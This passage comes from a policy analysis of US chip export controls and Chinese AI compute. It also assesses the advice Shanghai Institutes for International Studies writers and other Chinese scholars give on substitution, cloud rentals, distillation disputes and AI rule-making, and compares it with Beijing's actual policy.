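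Beijing's industrial policy and the controls both seem to have contributed to this. The policy came first, and the controls gave companies a reason to comply with it. Beijing had subsidised the industry since 2014 with limited results, because Chinese chipmakers preferred better foreign machines. CSIS argues, plausibly, that the controls changed their minds by making foreign supply unreliable. Beijing has also been giving orders. It reportedly requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their new equipment at home before it approves an expansion (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*).

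Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly as a result. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) ranks Naura, the largest of them, fifth in the world by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022.

Most of the gains are in equipment for older chips. Chinese firms supply around 40 per cent of the domestic market for etching and for depositing thin films, but they remain weak in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. TrendForce (2026) reported that the Chinese company SMEE was still testing a machine for 28-nanometre chips in early 2026. CSIS accepts that the controls have kept China from going much beyond 7 nanometres, and mentions a reported extreme ultraviolet prototype in Shenzhen, built by former ASML engineers with parts from older machines. A working prototype would be a serious achievement, but a factory needs machines that run reliably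 for years.

Zhang and Tang were right that pressure would speed up Chinese substitution, but the tightest controls have still worked. Substitution in chips has also been slower than planned. Made in China 2025 aimed for domestic producers to meet 70 per cent of China's chip demand by 2025, but they met about 30 per cent.

### Computing power for AI

AI developers need compute, the processing power of many advanced chips working together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, Huawei's output comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

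Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Combining this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they arrived at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The uncertainty is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

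| What is measured | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger campus | 81,000 | Cottier and Bye |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million | Cottier and Bye |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | Epoch AI |

China has enough electricity and land. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Washington restricted in December 2024. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, much of it from stockpiles or smuggling. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

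Some American supporters of the controls overstate the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures for 2026, a thirteenfold increase would be enough, though that is still far more than Huawei plans.

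Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting computing power in foreign data centres. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote use at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei will make that year. The November licence rule targets this practice. Parekh, citing The Information, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through such rentals and relied on them to train Kimi K3. Moonshot has since dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

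Chinese AI has therefore stayed close to the frontier with a good deal of foreign hardware, and we can tell little from its results so far about how it would do without that hardware. CSIS may be right that any American advantage will be short-lived, but on present figures the advantage would last until the 2030s.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has given the best sign that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for some work. On 1 December 2026 it released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and said the system was already serving large numbers of users. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the system typically took 277 milliseconds to begin answering requests that averaged about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

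Caching explains much of this high speed. DeepSeek had already stored 97.2 per cent of the input from earlier requests, so the chips had to process less than 3 per cent afresh. This is good engineering, and also a way for a company to cope with scarce chips.

Training a new model is harder than running a finished one because it ties up thousands of chips for weeks and exposes any fault in the software that links them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* sets out to check. Shan and Patel (2026),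 in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028, partly because it cannot buy the compute it needs elsewhere. The switch would therefore be both a success for Huawei and a sign that the controls are working.

### The dispute over distillation

China has much less compute, yet its models are only a few months behind. Distillation may be part of the reason. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the expense of finding out what good answers look like.

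In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials reportedly replied that distillation is a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

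This disagreement matters for judging the chip controls, because if Chinese models are close to the frontier mainly because they are distilled from American ones, their quality does not prove that the controls have failed. The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek's own researchers. Parekh reports that in internal discussions in October, they put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months and thought it could widen to nine if American companies stopped distillation completely. By that estimate, distillation narrows the gap by three to six months, but Chinese developers would be less than a year behind even without it.

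## What SIIS writers advise China to do

Chinese AI companies still depend on foreign chips that Washington can cut off. Much of the advice in *Global Review* is about how China can manage this risk by developing substitutes at home while keeping as much access to foreign technology as it can. Scholars from outside SIIS published the specific proposals on chips in 2023. SIIS's own report that year deals with international rules for AI.

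### Workarounds now, Chinese chips later

Zhang and Tang give the most practical advice. In the short term, they want China to get round the American controls. They advise Chinese buyers to work with foreign chipmakers to adjust the specifications of restricted processors, so that the chips comply with American rules while losing as little performance as possible. They also advise companies in the most advanced fields to rent computing power from cloud providers, which the controls did not cover at the time.

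Neither idea required a new factory, and Nvidia was already selling adjusted chips when the article came out. But both relied on gaps that Washington could close. It closed the first in October 2023, a few months after publication, and moved to close the second in November 2026 with its licence rule for overseas data centres. Three years of rented computing power were still worth having, and Zhang and Tang offered this only as a stopgap. A less obvious drawback is that a company that can rent Nvidia chips has less reason to put up with the faults of Huawei's.

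For the longer term, Zhang and Tang recommend a national effort to replace foreign chip technology, and they single out chiplets and RISC-V. A chiplet is a small piece of a processor that a factory makes separately and then joins to others in one package. Small pieces are less likely to contain a defect, so a chipmaker without the best machines can still assemble a fairly powerful processor. RISC-V is a free and open standard for the basic commands that a processor understands. Chinese designers can use it without a licence from a foreign company, and Zhang and Tang note that it lies outside American export controls.

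Neither technique removes the main bottleneck, because a package of chiplets still needs high-bandwidth memory and a RISC-V chip still needs a factory to make it. The article gives no budget or date for the programme.

### State money and foreign technology

Qin and Jiang of Fudan call their approach "new techno-nationalism", by which they mean that the state directs industrial development at home but follows international norms and stays open to foreign technology. Some scholars use the term for a harsher policy that treats exchanges of technology as a security matter and interferes with rival countries.

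Qin and Jiang take their model for the state's role from the United States. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, recommended large federal support for science, and they credit the resulting system with much of the country's post-war success. They want Beijing to spend more on research without concentrating the money in a few institutions. They also propose copying China's national chip investment fund in other industries, citing a study that found the fund had improved innovation among semiconductor companies.

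The proposal is concrete but expensive. Beijing set up the third phase of the chip fund in 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan. The proposal also risks waste and corruption, which the article does not discuss, although China's anti-corruption authorities had announced an investigation of the fund's head, Ding Wenwu, in July 2022. Zhang and Tang's complaint about rent-seeking in American chip subsidies applies to Chinese subsidies too.

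The argument for openness is economic as well as diplomatic. Qin and Jiang cite research showing that countries get more new technology from abroad than they invent themselves, and that innovation elsewhere makes a country's own research more productive. They accept that imported technology can no longer be the main source of China's progress, but they still want China to make it easier for foreign high-technology companies to invest there and sell to Chinese customers.

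Zhang and Tang also want foreign chip companies to build factories in China, attracted by the size of the market, while China speeds up the replacement of foreign products. It is hard to do both, because a foreign company that expects a Chinese competitor to replace it has good reason to keep its best technology at home. Beijing's reported quota for domestic equipment makes the problem worse by shrinking the market that is supposed to attract foreign companies.

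One solution would be for China to replace only the imports that Washington can cut off and buy everything else from the best supplier. Neither article says how officials should identify those imports, and the US has widened its controls so often that almost any imported component might eventually be cut off. Zhang and Tang expect the world to end up with separate American and Chinese chip systems, which they say would slow technical progress everywhere. They blame Washington for this split, but their own programme would contribute to it by helping to build the Chinese system.

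Qin and Jiang also advise Chinese companies to move some mature production abroad and concentrate on newer products at home. This advice is in tension with their warning about American efforts to draw basic manufacturing out of China. The difference is that Chinese companies would own the new factories and could keep them tied to suppliers in China, though the jobs would still leave.

### Finding partners among American allies

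Both articles recommend working with countries that Washington needs for its controls. Zhang and Tang suggest looking for gaps in the allied restrictions in South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and building closer ties with Singapore and Israel. The first three are sensible choices because they make equipment or memory chips that China lacks. However, the only incentive Zhang and Tang mention for these governments to defy the United States is access to China's market, which all three already had when two of them introduced controls in 2023.

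Qin and Jiang put more hope in Europe. They want China to encourage the European Union's "strategic autonomy", meaning its ability to act independently of the United States, and to use disagreements between Europe and Washington over digital trade, subsidies and standards. They list fields for joint research, including materials science, electronic engineering, food and biotechnology, climate and the oceans. Most of these fields are not closely related to advanced chips, so cooperation would be easier to arrange but would do little to relieve the chip shortage.

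European goodwill may also depend on what China does about the war in Ukraine. The same article notes that European governments wanted China to do more to end it. The article advises Beijing to settle disputes with its partners where possible and set aside the rest, but proposes no change in China's relations with Russia.

### Terms for competing with Washington

Qin and Jiang advise China to begin cooperation with the United States on shared interests, above all climate change. They suggest using the two countries' science and technology agreement for joint work on renewable energy, low-carbon transport and carbon capture, and later for work on disaster warnings and marine science. Subsequent events have made this advice harder to carry out. The two governments renewed the agreement in December 2024 but left out critical and emerging technologies, and Zhu and Ling list withdrawal from the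 Paris climate agreement among the first acts of Trump's second term.

A more original proposal is a bilateral agreement that would allow each country a moderate amount of techno-nationalism, such as excluding foreign companies on national security grounds or supporting strategic technologies, as long as it acted openly. Under such a deal, Beijing would have to drop its long-standing complaint about Huawei's exclusion from American networks, and Washington would have to drop its own about Chinese chip subsidies.

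But the examples do not include refusing to export chips or machines, which is the American policy that hurts China most. If the agreement prohibited this, Washington would have to abandon its main instrument, and if it allowed it, China would gain little. Qin and Jiang want verification and regular talks on technology policy to build trust, but they do not say whether the agreement should prohibit export controls.

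### The SIIS report on AI rules

Lu and colleagues argue in the institute's October 2023 report that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands are trying to monopolise international AI rule-making. As evidence, they list groups that China does not belong to, such as NATO, the AUKUS partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. They describe these as "small circles" whose members agree on standards or values among themselves and then promote them as rules for everyone.

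Developing countries fare worst in this account. They have little say in the rules, mostly have to accept standards set by richer countries, and get only a small share of the benefits of AI. The account attributes this partly to their weak AI industries and partly to their own lack of interest in rule-making.

They want China to make the United Nations the main forum for AI rules and to coordinate the positions of developing countries there. They also want China to help these countries develop and use AI, starting with promising markets in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and to share its experience of using AI in cities, medicine, schools and farming. They think Chinese technology companies should help lead the rule-making because these companies own most of the technology and know its risks best. The report does not discuss the possibility that companies might write rules to suit themselves.

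The report's most specific goals were agreement on the UN's Global Digital Compact in 2024 and a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. UN members adopted the compact in September 2024. The report is vaguer on access to AI. It covers sharing knowledge and resources and bringing developing countries into the AI supply chain. It does not mention chips or export controls, although a country needs chips to run its own AI.

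The argument about blocs is awkward because the writers accuse Western governments of seeking control of the rules, yet want China to compete for the leading role. They could fairly reply that a UN process, unlike NATO, includes every country. They also use the 2023 summit in The Hague on military AI to support two different points. They first cite it as an example of a Western agenda, because the organisers did not invite Russia, and later as a sign that great powers can cooperate, because China and the United States both endorsed its joint statement.

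The report also recommends a dialogue with the United States on AI safety and stability, to look for common ground and prevent misjudgements. China would give up little by doing this, and the two governments already held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation in talks in July 2026. That dispute is as much about commercial advantage as safety, which shows how hard it is to separate the two.

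### Lu Chuanying in English

Lu Chuanying, the first author of the 2023 report, was also writing for American readers while at SIIS. The commentaries appeared on China-US Focus, an English-language website run by a Hong Kong foundation. (Lu has since moved to Tongji University, and work published from there is not SIIS work.)

In July 2021 Lu argued that almost all technology eventually touches on cybersecurity, and that China and the United States could cooperate only if they trusted each other. That October, after Canada released the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou and China released two Canadians, Lu saw a chance to restore trust in science and technology. Lu also called a new crackdown on China ill-timed. In July 2022 Lu recommended "finite, feasible goals" for dialogue on one of the two countries' most disputed issues.

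The English commentaries and the Chinese report both recommend dialogue, but the commentaries are more conciliatory. They present technology as a problem the two countries can manage together, while the report presents rule-making as a contest that China should try to lead. This is partly because the commentaries are mostly about cybersecurity and the report is about AI. Lu was also critical in English, warning in a June 2021 commentary that other countries would copy American cyber-espionage unless governments agreed to limit it.

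Lu's earlier advice in English was more precise. In December 2015 Lu proposed that both countries share information about threats from third parties and promise not to attack financial institutions. An outsider could at least try to check whether a government had kept such a promise, whereas it is much harder to tell whether trust has been restored.

### How typical the advice is

Very little of this is peculiar to SIIS or its journal. *Mind the Gap* (Hoyle 2021), a survey from Victoria University of Wellington, examined articles on decoupling in mainland Chinese academic journals. Hoyle searched a large Chinese database for terms such as "Sino-US decoupling" and chose articles by relevance and by how often they had been cited or opened. The survey therefore covers prominent articles rather than a random sample, and all of them had to stay within what Chinese journals are permitted to print.

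Scholars in the survey often recommended opening further to the world while becoming more self-reliant, the same combination that Qin and Jiang proposed two years later. Some wanted better communication with Washington, and others a defensive strategy that would win China the moral high ground. Hoyle found a strong consensus that the United States had started the decoupling to contain China, and little serious engagement with American concerns. That lack of engagement helps to explain why the *Global Review* advice includes much about finding other suppliers but little about what China might change to reassure Washington.

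The survey also records a change in the meaning of "decoupling". Before the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese economists often used the word approvingly, to mean growth that no longer depended on demand from rich countries. Today's calls for self-reliance partly return to that meaning, but their supporters now want protection from American policy as well as from American recessions.

Other Chinese scholars give similar advice. In *美国对华经贸政策与中美经贸关系新趋势* (2023), an article on American economic policy towards China, Song Guoyou of Fudan University recommends that China concentrate on growth at home and try to strengthen the influence of economic interests on policy in Washington. Cai and Wang (2025) want China to respond actively to American pressure while keeping relations stable.

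A clear change in emphasis between 2019 and 2025 is difficult to show because the writers and their subjects differ from year to year. The 2023 articles are more technical than the general advice that Hoyle describes, which is natural after the chip controls of October 2022. In 2025 Zhu and Ling, two scholars in Nanjing, offer no list of recommendations. They say American pressure has stimulated Chinese innovation, see an opportunity to settle the new trade war through talks, and expect the two countries to continue their struggle without a complete break. This suggests that these two scholars, at least, are more confident that China can wait.

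### The advice and Chinese policy

Chinese policy resembles much of this advice, but in several cases the policy came first. Segal (2019), in *Seizing Core Technologies*, described Beijing's emerging response to American pressure as innovating more at home, protecting supply chains, diversifying its sources of foreign technology, and using diplomacy to stress the shared benefits of China's progress. *Global Review* printed similar advice four years later, which may have been more an explanation of government policy than a new proposal.

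The timing of the SIIS report on AI rules is just as inconclusive. Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the same month SIIS published the report. Both documents support a central role for the United Nations and a greater voice for developing countries, and oppose exclusive groups. The report also draws on five principles that China had presented to the UN Security Council in July, so the two may be similar because they share an official source.

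Beijing has gone further than the 2023 recommendations by imposing export controls of its own. In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and in April 2025 it did the same for several rare earths. An October 2025 rule would have covered some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, like the American foreign direct product rule, but Beijing suspended it for a year after Trump and Xi met. Neither Zhang and Tang nor Qin and Jiang recommend such controls in their closing advice, although Song approves of China's countermeasures against American sanctions.

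On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

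The exemptions preserve much of the openness that SIIS recommended in 2023. A company in Indonesia could still use a restricted Chinese model over the internet or download an open one, but the supplier would need Beijing's permission to let it run a restricted model on its own servers. That requirement would be similar to what Chinese scholars criticise the United States for, though on a much smaller scale.
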